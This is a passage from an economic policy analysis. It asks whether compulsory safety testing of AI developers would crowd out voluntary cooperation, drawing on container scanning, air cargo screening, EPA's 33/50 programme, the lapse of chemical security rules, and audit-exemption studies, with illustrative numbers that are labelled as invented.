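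A deadline in 2012 could affect decisions in 2008 because joining has upfront costs. Suppose a company must spend $40,000 on fences, seals and paperwork to join, and then gains $8,000 a year from faster imports, after running costs. It needs five years to recover its money, so it won't join if it expects that benefit to end in four. A company that has already spent the $40,000 has no reason to leave until the benefit ends. A distant mandate could therefore reduce new applications while total membership kept growing.

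CBP's records might have allowed a better test of crowding out. CTPAT also admits trucking companies that cross the Canadian and Mexican borders, and the scanning law does not apply to them. A researcher could compare their applications with those of sea importers, starting before October 2006, when Congress passed the earlier version. GAO's two 2008 accounts of the scanning law do not make this comparison. They suggest that people in the industry expected crowding out, but they do not measure whether it happened.

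### How much relief would have survived

The 2007 law covers only scanning and left CBP free to decide which containers to unpack, so CTPAT members could still get some relief. The industry officials' argument depends on a scan abroad ending all of it.

The effect on the participation threshold depends on how CBP would have made that decision. The table uses the earlier estimate that a day's delay costs about $134 per container. The other numbers are invented. They assume that imaging takes one day and unpacking takes four, and that before the law CBP images 1 percent of members' containers and unpacks 0.2 percent, compared with 6 percent and 1.2 percent for nonmembers.

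| | Saved by avoiding imaging | Saved by avoiding unpacking | Total reward per container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based inspection | $6.70 | $5.36 | $12.06 |
| Universal scanning, and CBP unpacks the containers with the highest risk scores | $0 | $5.36 | $5.36 |
| Universal scanning, and CBP unpacks only the containers that set off an alarm | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In the middle row, membership loses a little over half its value. An importer with $7,500 a year in added costs would need to ship about 1,400 containers a year to break even, up from about 620. Some members, mostly small ones, would leave, but the programme could survive.

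The last row assumes that members' containers set off alarms as often as anyone else's, so CTPAT status would make no difference. The law itself would not have required this, but it might happen if universal scanning led officials to trust the machines and stop using risk scores. However, with twenty times as many images and too few people to study them, CBP would have good reason to use risk scores to choose which images to study closely, and membership could still lower a company's score.

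### Extensions and the position in 2026

DHS expected to miss the deadline well before it arrived. A later GAO report found that DHS planned an extension for all foreign ports by July 2012, and that CBP had done no cost-benefit analysis. Janet Napolitano, then Secretary of Homeland Security, notified Congress of the first extension on 2 May 2012. According to FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans*, she said that scanning would harm trade and that foreign ports lacked the space or layout for it. The law requires at least two such problems for an extension.

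Her successor, Jeh Johnson, extended the deadline again in May 2014 and strongly opposed the mandate in his letter to Congress, as Naylor Network reported. The Loadstar's *US port capacity* quotes him calling full compliance "highly improbable, hugely expensive" even in the long term. DHS took a friendlier tone in May 2016. The Maritime Executive's *The 100 Percent Solution* reports that Johnson committed the department to work towards full scanning and DHS asked for ideas on how to achieve it.

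A month later, CBO estimated that scanning and imaging all US-bound containers abroad would cost $12 billion to $32 billion over ten years, or $100 to $270 per container at 12 million containers a year. CBO noted that imaging more containers at American ports would be considerably cheaper. Defense Daily's *CBO Estimates Costs Of 100 Percent Overseas Container Scanning* reported then that nobody had yet acted on the mandate.

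Some members of Congress blamed DHS for the lack of progress. At a 2016 hearing that FreightWaves covered, Representative Janice Hahn argued that technology companies would not invest in better scanners while DHS kept disparaging the idea. This is a serious argument for a firm deadline, because companies have little reason to develop the equipment needed to meet a deadline if they believe the government will always extend it.

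The requirement is still in the U.S. Code. Another provision, from 2018, orders DHS to seek better scanning technology for domestic ports and mentions full scanning only for high-risk containers. In January 2026, more than eighteen years after Congress voted for universal scanning abroad, GAO still described a risk-based inspection system.

CTPAT has grown by roughly 30 percent since 2008, to almost 11,000 members. This growth is not evidence for or against the claim that the mandate would have emptied the programme, because the mandate never applied in full and members never lost the relief it was expected to take away. The law may even have helped CTPAT, since importers who feared universal scanning had a reason to show that the alternative worked. The shares of trade that CBP has reported can't be compared to measure growth, because the older figure of about 30 percent counts sea containers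 and the recent one of over 51 percent counts all imports by value.

Membership will soon be an even poorer guide to companies' willingness to cooperate, because from 5 January 2027, foreign companies that act as the legally responsible importer must have CTPAT validation or use a customs broker that has it. National Law Review's *U.S. Customs Issues Interim Final Rule Updating Requirements for Importers of Record* says that only Canadian companies can currently qualify as foreign importers in CTPAT. The rest will need a validated broker, and only 643 of 3,100 brokers are validated. The rule mainly addresses unpaid duties. Benesch's *Foreign Importers Of Record* (2026) reports that CBP audits found $1.16 billion in lost revenue from foreign importers since 2020, of which CBP recovered 3.1 percent.

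Many brokers will presumably apply for validation to keep their foreign clients or win new ones, which is a far greater reward for joining than a slightly shorter queue. CBP is also considering new rewards for members that track their supply chains, according to National Law Review's *CBP Requests Comments on Proposed Import Disclosure Requirements*. A mandate can evidently increase membership of a voluntary programme that offers a way to comply with the mandate.

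### Members without much checking

GAO's 2026 review also shows why membership is a poor measure of security. It found that 480 members, or about 4 percent, were involved in approximately 2,200 security incidents in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Just under half of the incidents involved drugs. A member's involvement does not prove negligence, because smugglers can exploit careful companies too.

CBP's response to these incidents was inconsistent. In several cases it recorded that it would not investigate a member and took no action, without explaining why. One member kept its status after an incident in 2021 and was involved in dozens more before CBP suspended it two years later. GAO could not determine how often CBP suspended or removed members after incidents because the agency's data on this were too unreliable.

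A programme like this can easily keep its members, since the careless ones still get their inspection relief. Weak enforcement encourages more of them to be careless, as Bakshi and Gans's condition for honesty shows. Suppose the relief is worth $27 per container, CBP audits a third of members each year, and a member caught skipping its precautions loses the relief and pays a $27 penalty. Members then do better by being honest if their precautions cost less than $18 per container. If CBP acts on only half of the cheating it finds, that limit falls to $9, and members with costs between $9 and $18 do better by staying in the programme and cheating.

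CBP has limited means to check members more closely. The programme's budget stayed at $40.5 million a year from 2020 to 2025, or about $3,700 per member. CBP has to use this to review the security of members and of the companies in their supply chains. GAO reported in April 2008 that verifying members' security remained a challenge, and GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* reported a backlog of these checks at the end of 2020. Every expulsion also reduces the share of imports that the programme can claim to cover, so CBP may be slow to expel members if it values this figure.

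The case against a mandate is weaker if members take few extra precautions, because a law that drives them out of the programme would then reduce security very little. GAO's findings do not show that most members are careless, but CBP cannot easily show that they take proper precautions. Supporters of universal scanning face a similar problem, because a law that required a scan of every container would not have ensured that the scans were any good. In 2008 GAO found that CBP did not systematically collect information on how well foreign ports examined containers, and could not make foreign governments use particular equipment.

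### Air cargo and the Certified Cargo Screening Program

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees security at American airports, was responsible for the air cargo mandate. The law required 50 percent of cargo on passenger aircraft to be screened by February 2009 and 100 percent by August 2010, with security comparable to that for checked baggage. Screening is defined more strictly here than for sea containers and requires a physical check, such as an x-ray, a test for traces of explosives, a sniffer dog or a search by hand. TSA could not meet the requirement just by reviewing paperwork or confirming that it knew the shipper.

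That ruled out exemptions based on trust alone. The air cargo law appeared to threaten voluntary cooperation more than the container law did, because it covered the inspection that a trusted company would want to avoid.

Freight forwarders collect goods from many shippers and often deliver them to airlines on large wrapped pallets. TSA had not approved any technology that could screen a whole pallet, so an airline would have to take it apart, check the individual pieces and rebuild it. If airlines did all of this at the airport in the hours before departure, the congestion would cause cargo to miss its flights.

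TSA responded with the Certified Cargo Screening Program, which lets manufacturers, warehouse operators and freight forwarders volunteer to screen cargo at their own premises. They must secure the building, vet and train staff, use approved methods, accept TSA inspections and protect the cargo from tampering on the way to the airport. The airline can then load the cargo without screening it again. A company that doesn't join can still send cargo by passenger aircraft, but somebody else has to screen it, and it may have to wait in the airport queue.

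The mandate increases the reward for joining. Suppose, using invented numbers, that airport screening takes half a day, a day's delay costs 1 percent of a shipment's value, and a shipment is worth $50,000. Avoiding the queue is then worth $250. If airlines screened only a tenth of shipments before the law, membership would have saved an average of $25 per shipment, compared with $250 under the law. The company has to subtract the cost of doing the screening itself, which can be much lower if it checks goods as it packs them, so that it never has to unwrap a pallet.

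Nevertheless, fewer shippers joined at first than TSA had aimed for. GAO reported the shortfall in June 2010, two months before the deadline, and doubted that the industry could reach 100 percent on time without disrupting trade. One likely reason for the shortfall is that shippers could leave inspection to their freight forwarders. A forwarder can spread the cost of equipment across many customers, unlike a factory that sends a few boxes a week.

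GAO also found that TSA had not finished working out how many inspectors it needed to oversee the programme, and that it relied on companies' self-reported screening figures without verifying them. CTPAT has similar problems, but a missed check matters more in TSA's programme. A careless CTPAT member makes a later customs inspection more important, whereas an airline may load a certified company's cargo with no further screening.

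The two laws differed in how far a company's own security work could count towards the mandate. The container law specifies the equipment, place and time of the scan, so nothing an importer does at its own factory counts towards compliance. The importer's security work and the mandatory scan are separate costs, and scanning every container would have removed part of the reward for that work. The air cargo law requires a physical check before cargo flies, but TSA could let companies do the check themselves, so a shipper's own work became a way to comply. Proposals for certified private testers of AI models rest on a similar idea.

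The two laws differed in jurisdiction as well as design. TSA has authority over American airports and the companies that use them, but the container law depended on hundreds of ports in countries that had not agreed to it. Jurisdiction also affected air cargo. TSA applied the full requirement to cargo on flights within and from the United States in August 2010, but did not apply it to passenger flights arriving from abroad until December 2012. A more flexible container law might still have stalled in foreign ports.

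The air cargo programme also had no existing members who could leave, because TSA created it to carry out the mandate. Its volunteers do work that the law requires somebody to do. Their participation shows that universal inspection can attract companies to a voluntary programme when joining lets them avoid a worse queue, but it is little evidence of whether they would have done more for security without the mandate.

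## Whether regulatory pressure raises or lowers cooperation

Shippers joined TSA's cargo programme because a law was in force and membership made it less burdensome. Firms can also volunteer in the hope of preventing a law or getting a milder one. This benefit, *F* in the inequality for joining, loses most of its value once a law has passed. The inequality leaves out a psychological argument, that people who would have cooperated freely become less willing when compelled.

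### Bargaining under a threat

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) describes a regulator and a firm negotiating over how much pollution the firm will cut. If they fail to agree, the legislature may pass a law requiring a cut. The firm compares the cost of the agreement with the cost of the law multiplied by the chance that it passes. The regulator compares the cut the firm offers with the cut it can expect from the legislature.

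The same reasoning applies to safety testing. Suppose a proposed law would require 10 staff-months of testing a year. Each staff-month costs the firm $10,000 if it can choose its own methods and $15,000 if it has to follow the law's, so the law would cost it $150,000 a year. If the firm refuses an agreement and the law then has a 40 percent chance of passing, the firm's expected cost is $60,000. It will therefore agree to up to 6 staff-months of testing by its own methods, which would cost the same amount. A regulator that cares only about the amount of testing can expect an average of 4 staff-months without an agreement, so it will accept any offer above 4.

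| Chance of the law without an agreement | Least the regulator accepts (staff-months) | Most the firm offers (staff-months) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 4 | 6 |
| 80% | 8 | 12 |

Both limits rise with the probability of legislation. They differ because the firm can do the work more cheaply in its own way, and bargaining power determines where between them the two sides settle. If the firm has all the power, the public gets no more testing than it could have expected from the legislature. If the regulator has it, an 80 percent chance of legislation produces 12 staff-months of testing, which is more than the law would require. Segerson and Miceli therefore conclude that voluntary agreements can be better or worse for the environment, depending on factors that include the strength of the threat and who has more bargaining power.

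Firms can also change the probability of a law by lobbying against it. Glachant (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, therefore models this probability as the result of a lobbying contest. In the example, suppose the firm could spend $30,000 on lobbying and lower the chance of the law from 80 to 40 percent. Refusing to agree would then cost it $90,000 in all, instead of $120,000, and the most it would offer would fall from 12 staff-months to 9. A threat is worth less to the regulator when firms can fight it cheaply. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, adds the possibility that a firm may not do what it agreed to. This could matter a good deal in practice, as the unchecked promises in EPA's 33/50 programme suggest.

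Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, present a theory without the negotiations. Members of the public have to spend time and money to get a law passed, and firms can clean up just enough to make campaigning not worthwhile. Suppose a law would be worth $100,000 to a group of residents and campaigning for it would cost them $60,000. If firms voluntarily deliver 40 percent of what the law would achieve, the rest is worth only $60,000 to the residents, so they gain nothing by campaigning. If campaigning costs $30,000, firms have to deliver 70 percent. Greater pressure again brings more voluntary effort, although always less than the law would require. The residents in this example end up as well off as if they had campaigned and won, because they save the cost of the campaign.

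Maxwell and colleagues report that growing membership of conservation groups, which they use as a measure of the threat of new laws, led firms to reduce their releases of toxic chemicals. Membership is an imperfect measure, though, because people who join such groups may also boycott companies, sue them or complain to the local factory, and a company could cut its releases in response to any of these without worrying about new laws.

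Lyon, one of the three economists, also suggests in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000) that a government may offer firms technical help and good publicity because political opposition makes an environmental tax impossible. A voluntary programme would then be a sign that the threat of a tax was weak. This makes it hard to infer much from timing alone. The agreements that CAISI signed in May 2026, a month before the executive order on early access, could reflect developers' fear of a law or the government's inability to pass one.

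### After the law passes

Once the law in the example is in force, the firm has to do 10 staff-months of testing. That is an improvement only if the threat of the law had produced less. Under a 40 percent threat, an agreement yields at most 6 staff-months, so the law adds at least 4. Under an 80 percent threat, a regulator that bargained well would have secured 12, so the law reduces the total by 2. By this route, a law reduces effort only if the threat was strong and the regulator bargained well, or if the legislature passes something weaker than it had threatened.

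Part of the motive for voluntary work remains if a stricter law could follow. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the legislature will later raise the requirement from 10 to 16 staff-months, unless the industry shows that the increase is unnecessary. The extra 6 would cost the firm $90,000, so it will spend up to $18,000 to avoid them. That buys 1.8 staff-months of voluntary work, which is far less than the 12 that the original threat could produce, but it comes on top of the compulsory 10.

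It is hard to say in general whether a first law makes a second more likely. Legislators may feel that they have dealt with the problem, but campaigners who have won once already have an organisation, and a statute often lets an agency tighten the rules without another vote. For example, when the law behind security standards for chemical plants expired in 2023, officials were planning to propose tougher physical and cyber security standards, according to Murray (2023) in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*.

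The prospect of stricter rules can also discourage extra effort. A firm that tests more than it has to shows the regulator that more testing is feasible, and the regulator may then require it of everyone. Firms that expect this have a reason to do only the required testing, or at least to keep quiet about any extra testing they do.

### Who joined 33/50, and what it achieved

EPA's 33/50 programme is a well-studied case of firms volunteering under pressure, although much of the pressure came from existing rules. In early 1991, EPA invited the 509 companies with the largest releases, and that July it invited another 4,534. By 1995 it had invited 10,167, of which 1,294 joined. EPA said that joining would not affect enforcement. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, suspected that it did, and tested this using records from 1989 to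 1995 for 319 manufacturers with 1,257 facilities.

Companies that had faced an enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 were about 12 percentage points more likely to join, in a sample where roughly half of the companies joined. Companies inspected more often in those years were also more likely to join. These estimates control for company size, which is important because participants had on average almost seven times as many employees as non-participants.

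Members then received lighter treatment. The table gives the share of facilities that had at least one inspection, or at least one enforcement action, in an average year.

| | 1989–91 | 1992–95 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection, participants | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| Inspection, non-participants | 25.4% | 28.2% |
| Enforcement action, participants | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Enforcement action, non-participants | 6.1% | 10.6% |

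After adjusting for other differences, Innes and Sam estimate that by 1995 participation had reduced the number of inspections at a facility by 37 percent and the likelihood of an enforcement action by 44 percent. Using a second model, they estimate that it reduced the chance of any inspection by 26 percent. They tested whether some hidden trait of the companies explained both joining and lighter treatment, and found no sign of one. However, the estimate for the number of inspections depends heavily on the adjustments, because in the raw data that number rose equally for participants and nonparticipants.

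Economists disagree more about whether the programme reduced pollution. Khanna and Damon (1999) studied chemical companies from 1991 to 1993, corrected for the fact that companies chose whether to join, and found that the programme reduced releases. Innes and Sam report that estimate as less than 19 percent. Vidovic and Khanna (2007) argued that the effect disappears after controlling for the general trend over time. Innes and Sam controlled for the trend in a wider range of industries and still found a reduction of over 45 percent of participants' 1990 emissions.

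To deal with self-selection, Innes and Sam first estimate how likely each company was to join, given its size, enforcement record and other traits. From this they calculate a correction for hidden traits that might affect both joining and pollution. One version of their model also compares each company with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between companies. The correction relies partly on the assumption that a company's enforcement record from 1989 and 1990 affected its later pollution only by making it join. This is questionable because a company could well clean up after an enforcement action whether or not it joined.

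The estimate of 45 percent is probably too high for another reason. The model measures releases in pounds, weighted by toxicity, and subtracts the same number of pounds from every company's releases to account for each year's general trend. The average participant released about 0.9 million weighted pounds in 1990, and the average non-participant about 0.12 million. If every company had cut its releases by a third, participants would have cut 0.3 million pounds each and the others 0.04 million, and most of that difference could have been counted as an effect of the programme. The gap was much smaller in percentage terms, with releases falling between 1991 and 1995 by an average of 50 percent at participants and 34 percent at non-participants.

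The timing is also a little suspicious. Innes and Sam attribute between 70 and 85 percent of the effect to 1992, the first full year after companies joined, and some companies may have signed up because they were about to make reductions anyway. Innes and Sam answer the related criticism that companies joined because they had already made their reductions. This is unlikely, because future participants cut their releases by only 18.5 percent between 1988 and 1990, compared with 35.5 percent for the others. But participants may have been late in making reductions that the others had already made.

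Innes and Sam also found some support for the theory that firms try to forestall new rules. Companies in states with more Sierra Club members per head were more likely to join the program, and 1 percent higher membership was associated with roughly 0.3 percent lower releases. Both effects weakened as membership rose, and the effect on releases was only marginally significant.

For mandates, the finding about enforcement matters more than the size of the pollution effect. Companies volunteered partly because they were already subject to clean-air law and inspectors had discretion over how to apply it. A compulsory regime can therefore make a voluntary programme attractive. The study doesn't show what happens when the legislature makes the voluntary act itself compulsory or removes the inspectors' discretion.

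### Confession after inspection

Inspectors' attention also seems to make companies more willing to report their own violations. EPA's Audit Policy reduces penalties for companies that find a violation, report it promptly and correct it. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report violations if they had recently experienced one of several kinds of enforcement, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported.

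Short and Toffel want to explain why facilities decide to report their own violations, so they don't need to correct for self-selection as the studies of 33/50 do. But regulators choose which facilities to inspect. If they pick facilities that have more violations, those facilities also have more to report, and self-reports would follow inspections even if inspections made no facility more willing to report. Controlling for a facility's past compliance solves this problem only if the regulators knew nothing else about the facility.

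The disclosures may also matter less than their number suggests. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* that the violations companies disclosed under the policy were typically minor compared with those EPA found itself. A company under scrutiny might report a few late forms to show good faith and keep quiet about anything serious.

### When the chemical security law lapsed

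If mandates suppress voluntary cooperation, some of it might return when a mandate ends. Congress nearly tested this in July 2023, when it let the authority for the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) expire. DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had identified about 3,200 of roughly 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk under CFATS. According to GAO's *Chemical Security*, the high-risk facilities had to meet 18 security standards, and CISA was to inspect them every two years.

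*State of Chemical Security* (Murray, 2024) reports that CISA had carried out 14,105 inspections under the programme since 2008 but carried out none in the following year. CISA estimated that it had missed about 1,650 inspections. Murray, who ran CISA's chemical security work, calculated that about 577 facilities might have an undiscovered gap, because 35 percent of past inspections had found at least one problem that the facility had to fix.

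The voluntary alternative was ChemLock, which offers free security assessments, exercises and training to any facility with dangerous chemicals. CISA launched it in 2021, while the mandate was still in force, and facilities under CFATS could use it too, according to CISA's *Chemical Security Quarterly* (2022). After the lapse, CISA expanded ChemLock's services, and the Press Herald reported that the agency was moving staff to the programme. CISA could still visit facilities that asked for help but could not make them fix anything.

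CISA does not seem to have published a count of how many facilities asked for ChemLock services. Its *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions*, filed in 2026, estimates 450 requests a year. Even if each request came from a different high-risk facility, that would be about 14 percent of those facilities. Agencies make these estimates to calculate how much time their forms will take, so the figure is weak evidence of actual demand. But CISA evidently did not expect most of the facilities it used to inspect to request its services.

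The evidence on company behaviour mostly counts against the idea that cooperation would recover. Murray lists cuts in security staff, discontinued security measures, more chemicals in unsecured places, and fewer and later incident reports. She gives no numbers, and CISA was asking Congress to restore the programme at the time. It is unclear whether incident reports fell only because the law no longer required them, or whether companies also stopped making reports that had always been voluntary. Only the second would be a loss of voluntary cooperation.

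Researchers may never get a proper answer. In June 2026 CISA told GAO that it had not assessed how the lapse affected security, and it no longer keeps the old programme's data in a form that GAO could readily review. The comparison also became much harder in 2025, when CISA's active staff for chemical security fell from 214 to 52 and it stopped most of ChemLock's on-site assessments, so a facility that received no visit in 2026 may still have wanted one. The period from July 2023 to the end of 2024 is the most useful, but it is short, and the old rules could still have affected security then, because fences and cameras remained in place and companies that expected Congress to restore the rules had a reason to maintain their security plans.

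The regulated companies wanted the law back. In *By the Numbers* (2024), the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main association, called on Congress to reinstate it. One likely reason is that the mandate came with a service companies could not get elsewhere. CISA checked employees' names against the government's terrorist watchlist. ICIS's *No end in sight for lapse of US chemical anti-terrorism program* (2024) reports that companies had been submitting about 300 names a day. Over the life of the programme, the checks covered roughly 500,000 people and identified 13 who were on the list. The checks ended when the law expired. GAO has recommended that CISA find a way to offer them voluntarily, but DHS has refused, partly because it no longer has the legal framework it used before.

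Ending the mandate reduced the benefit *I* in the inequality, which is the information companies got from working with the government. A voluntary programme may therefore lack what made the compulsory one useful. Companies may also have preferred one federal rule to several state ones, since Murray mentions pressure on states to regulate after the lapse.

### Whether control makes people less willing

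The psychological argument is that compulsion changes how people see a task. A parent who collects a child on time out of consideration for the teacher may feel differently once there is a charge for being late. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) tested the effect of such a charge at ten day-care centres in Haifa. After four weeks, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels (about $3) for arriving more than ten minutes late. Lateness there roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine about twelve weeks later.

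That last result makes the lapse of the chemical mandate harder to interpret. If companies react as these parents did, ending a mandate will not restore their goodwill. Weak demand for ChemLock after 2023 would therefore be consistent with the psychological argument, but also with the simpler view that companies never had much goodwill to lose.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine may have affected parents by giving them information. Parents hadn't known how the centre would react if they were often late, and the fine showed them that the worst that would happen was a charge of 10 shekels. This explanation applies fairly easily to companies because it doesn't depend on feelings. A developer that cooperates because it is unsure what the government might do could cooperate less after seeing a law with trivial penalties. A law with serious penalties would not have this effect.

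Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested the effect of distrust more directly. In their laboratory game, one player received 120 points and chose how many to give to a second player, who got two points for each one given. The second player could first impose a minimum or leave the choice open. With a minimum of 5 points, people gave about 12 on average, compared with about 25 when they were left free. Many of those who gave less said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. With a minimum of 20 points, people gave about 25 on average, compared with 27 when they were left free. As in the earlier example of the ten firms, a weak requirement did more harm than a strong one, although here even the strong one brought no gain.

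Other researchers have found smaller effects. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment four times with the low and medium minimums. They again found that control made people less willing to cooperate, but usually not by enough to make it backfire. *Legitimacy of Control* (Schnedler and Vadovic, 2011) found that people resented a minimum less when it seemed legitimate, for instance because it was not aimed at them in particular. This is somewhat reassuring about blanket mandates, because a law that requires every developer to submit to testing expresses less distrust of any one of them than an order to a single company would.

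### From people to companies

It is unclear how much of this applies to companies. In the experiments, one person reacts at once to another's decision. In a company, lawyers, managers and directors may all have a say in whether to cooperate with a regulator, and they will probably ask what it will cost. A company that volunteers in order to get fewer inspections isn't acting out of goodwill, so it has none to withdraw. But individual employees may still react as people did in the experiments. A safety engineer who used to ring an official about a worrying result may stop if the call now has to go through the legal department, even if nobody more senior decided that the calls should stop.

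*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) provides some evidence from US industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities that had promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions. The psychological argument predicts the second result, but there is a more ordinary explanation too. A company that promises something only because it fears a penalty has less reason to keep its word once the threat has passed. Whichever explanation is right, close observation and explicit threats had opposite effects, and a testing mandate can involve a lot of observation with little explicit threat.

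The chemical programme seems to have worked this way. CISA took 108 enforcement actions in fifteen years, or fewer than one for every hundred inspections, and made more than 10,000 visits to help companies comply. The security director of Brenntag, a chemical distributor, told the Press Herald that the programme focused on helping companies find and fix problems rather than just fining them.

Company and industry representatives told GAO that their long-standing contacts at CISA knew their facilities well, and that they could discuss weaknesses candidly without fear of sanctions. GAO spoke to only six companies and three associations, some of them on CISA's recommendation, so others may have had worse experiences. Still, these companies had been open with an agency that could inspect and penalise them. They said their trust in CISA eroded when it lost the staff they knew, which happened about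 two years after the mandate ended.

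## What voluntary testing signals when everyone must be tested

Customers, lenders and investors, as well as regulators, notice when a company volunteers. They may take it as a sign that the company has little to hide, which is the benefit *S* in the inequality for joining. Economists call such an act a signal if good firms can manage it and bad firms can't. A law that makes everyone take the same test removes the choice, so outsiders can no longer learn anything from a company's taking it, though they may still learn something from the results.

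### A careful developer and a careless one

Suppose half of all developers are careful and half are careless, and customers can't tell them apart. A contract with a careful developer is worth $100,000 to a customer, but one with a careless developer is worth only $60,000 because something is more likely to go wrong. Customers therefore pay every developer the average, $80,000.

A public body then offers a confidential test, which takes up $10,000 of a developer's staff time. A developer that fails has to delay other sales while it makes repairs, and loses $60,000. Careful developers fail 10 percent of the time and careless ones 70 percent, so the test costs a careful developer $16,000 on average and a careless one $52,000. (Assume that repairs fix the fault the testers found but not the habits that caused it, so the contracts are worth the same as before.)

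If customers believe that only careful developers volunteer, they pay volunteers $100,000 and everyone else $60,000. Volunteering then brings in an extra $40,000, which is more than the $16,000 it costs a careful developer but less than the $52,000 it costs any other developer. Only careful developers volunteer, so the customers' belief is correct, and they can tell who is careful without seeing any test results.

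This works only while the extra income is between the two costs. If a contract with a careless developer were worth $40,000, volunteering would bring in an extra $60,000, and careless developers would volunteer too. A programme that costs too little to join, as EPA's 33/50 did, also attracts careless firms.

The table shows what happens when the test is compulsory. In the third row, developers must pass before they can sell but can repair and retake the test in private, so every product on sale has passed and customers go back to paying the average. In the fourth row, the government publishes whether each developer passed the first time. Three quarters of those that pass are careful, and customers pay them $90,000. Only one in eight of those that fail are careful, and customers pay them $65,000. The last row divides the passes into a high grade and a middle grade. Of the careful developers,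 70 percent get the high grade and 20 percent the middle, compared with 5 percent and 25 percent of the careless ones.

| | Average price, careful | Average price, careless | Careful developer's income after testing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Voluntary test, confidential results | $100,000 | $60,000 | $84,000 |
| Compulsory test, only passing products on sale | $80,000 | $80,000 | $64,000 |
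| Compulsory test, first result published as pass or fail | $87,500 | $72,500 | $71,500 |
| Compulsory test, first result published in three grades | $90,200 | $69,800 | $74,200 |

Customers learn more from a mandate that publishes grades than from one that publishes only pass or fail. With these numbers, they still learn less from the grades than they did from seeing which developers volunteered. A more demanding test with finer grades could reverse this, especially if some careless developers had been volunteering.

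The careful developer does worse under every mandate than it did with the voluntary test, and worse even than with no test, so it has a reason to oppose the law. But that loss does not mean less safety, because the signal in this example mostly moves money between developers. Compared with no test, the voluntary test makes the careful developer $4,000 better off and the careless one $20,000 worse off.

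### British companies that no longer needed an audit

The closest natural experiment comes from company audits. From 1967 the UK required every private company, meaning one whose shares and debt don't trade on a market, to have an independent auditor check its accounts. In 1994 the government began to exempt small companies. The limit was initially £90,000 in annual sales and had risen to £5.6 million by 2004. Exempt companies could keep or drop their auditor, and lenders could see which they did.

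Lennox and Pittman, in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits* (2011), used this change to separate the value of an audit from the value of choosing one. They focused on companies that were audited both before and after the exemption, so lenders had no more assurance than before. The only new information was that these companies wanted an audit even when they could go without one. Their credit ratings rose. Ratings fell for companies that dropped the audit, but this result is harder to interpret because those companies lost the auditor's assurance and also sent a bad signal.

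Dedman and Kausar (2012) found a similar pattern after the same change. Companies that kept the audit had higher credit scores than those that dropped it, although they were less profitable. This makes it less likely that the raters were simply rewarding better financial results.

A rating matters to a company mainly if lenders act on it. Kausar, Shroff and White (2016) found in *Real effects of the audit choice* that companies that voluntarily kept the audit increased their debt by 4 to 7 percent and their investment by 7 to 12 percent. Their cost of debt was 4 to 9 percent lower, and their operating income was 6 to 12 percent higher. The effects were stronger for companies that had trouble raising money and weaker for those that had other ways to reassure lenders, as one would expect if the audit worked as a signal.

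However, the companies chose whether to keep the audit, and some may have kept it because they were already planning to borrow. Dedman and colleagues (2014) found that newly exempted companies were more likely to choose an audit if they wanted to raise capital. Such companies might have borrowed and invested more regardless of what lenders thought of the audit. The lower cost of debt is harder to explain this way, since planning to borrow more does not usually make borrowing cheaper.

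These studies mostly look at what happens when a mandate ends, whereas the worry about AI testing is about a mandate beginning. Kausar and colleagues also examined companies that came back under the audit requirement. These companies reduced their debt and investment, and their cost of debt rose, as the signalling argument predicts when lenders can no longer see whether a company would have chosen to be audited. But these companies presumably came back under the requirement because they had grown past the limit, and growth often slows after a strong period, so the changes may have had another cause.

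In South Korea, audits are voluntary for companies below a certain size. Kim and colleagues (2011) found that companies that went from no audit to a voluntary one saved more on interest than companies that went from no audit to a compulsory one. Both groups gained an auditor, so the gap may reflect what choosing an audit signals to lenders. But companies that cross the size threshold may also differ from those that volunteer in other ways, so the signal may not explain the whole gap.

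### Where the signal was weak

Norway exempted its smallest companies from mandatory audits in 2011. Langli (2015) found no sign that companies that dropped the audit paid higher interest or had more trouble getting credit, and estimated that each saved about 20,000 kroner (€2,000) a year after other costs. In the United States, Cassar and colleagues (2015) also found that audited accounts made no difference to small businesses' cost of debt or chance of getting a loan. A bank that lends to a very small firm may know the owner or take the owner's house as security, so it may have little use for the signal an audit provides.

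Whether an audit pays for itself through lower interest also depends on how much the company borrows. If the British estimates are proportional reductions in the cost of debt, a company that would otherwise pay 8 percent interest would pay between 7.3 and 7.7 percent. To recover the cost of a £5,000 audit (an invented figure), it would need loans of at least £700,000, and perhaps as much as £1.6 million.

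Most small companies evidently decided an audit wasn't worth it. In a survey before the limit rose, 63 percent of the British companies that expected an exemption said they would keep the audit. Among somewhat larger companies exempted in 2004, with average assets of £1.2 million, 71 percent kept their auditor in the first year and 52 percent in the third. Liu and Skerratt (2017) followed smaller companies for longer and found that the share with an audit fell from 50.6 percent in 2006 to 9.5 percent in 2013. Among the very smallest, it fell from 47.3 to 4.5 percent.

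Most of the audits had therefore happened because of the mandate. Ending it let a minority of companies distinguish themselves but left the accounts of many others unchecked. Some of the resulting harm fell on people outside the loan market. Langli found that tax returns got worse at Norwegian companies that dropped the audit and had no help from an accountant. A company deciding whether to keep its auditor has little reason to consider that harm.

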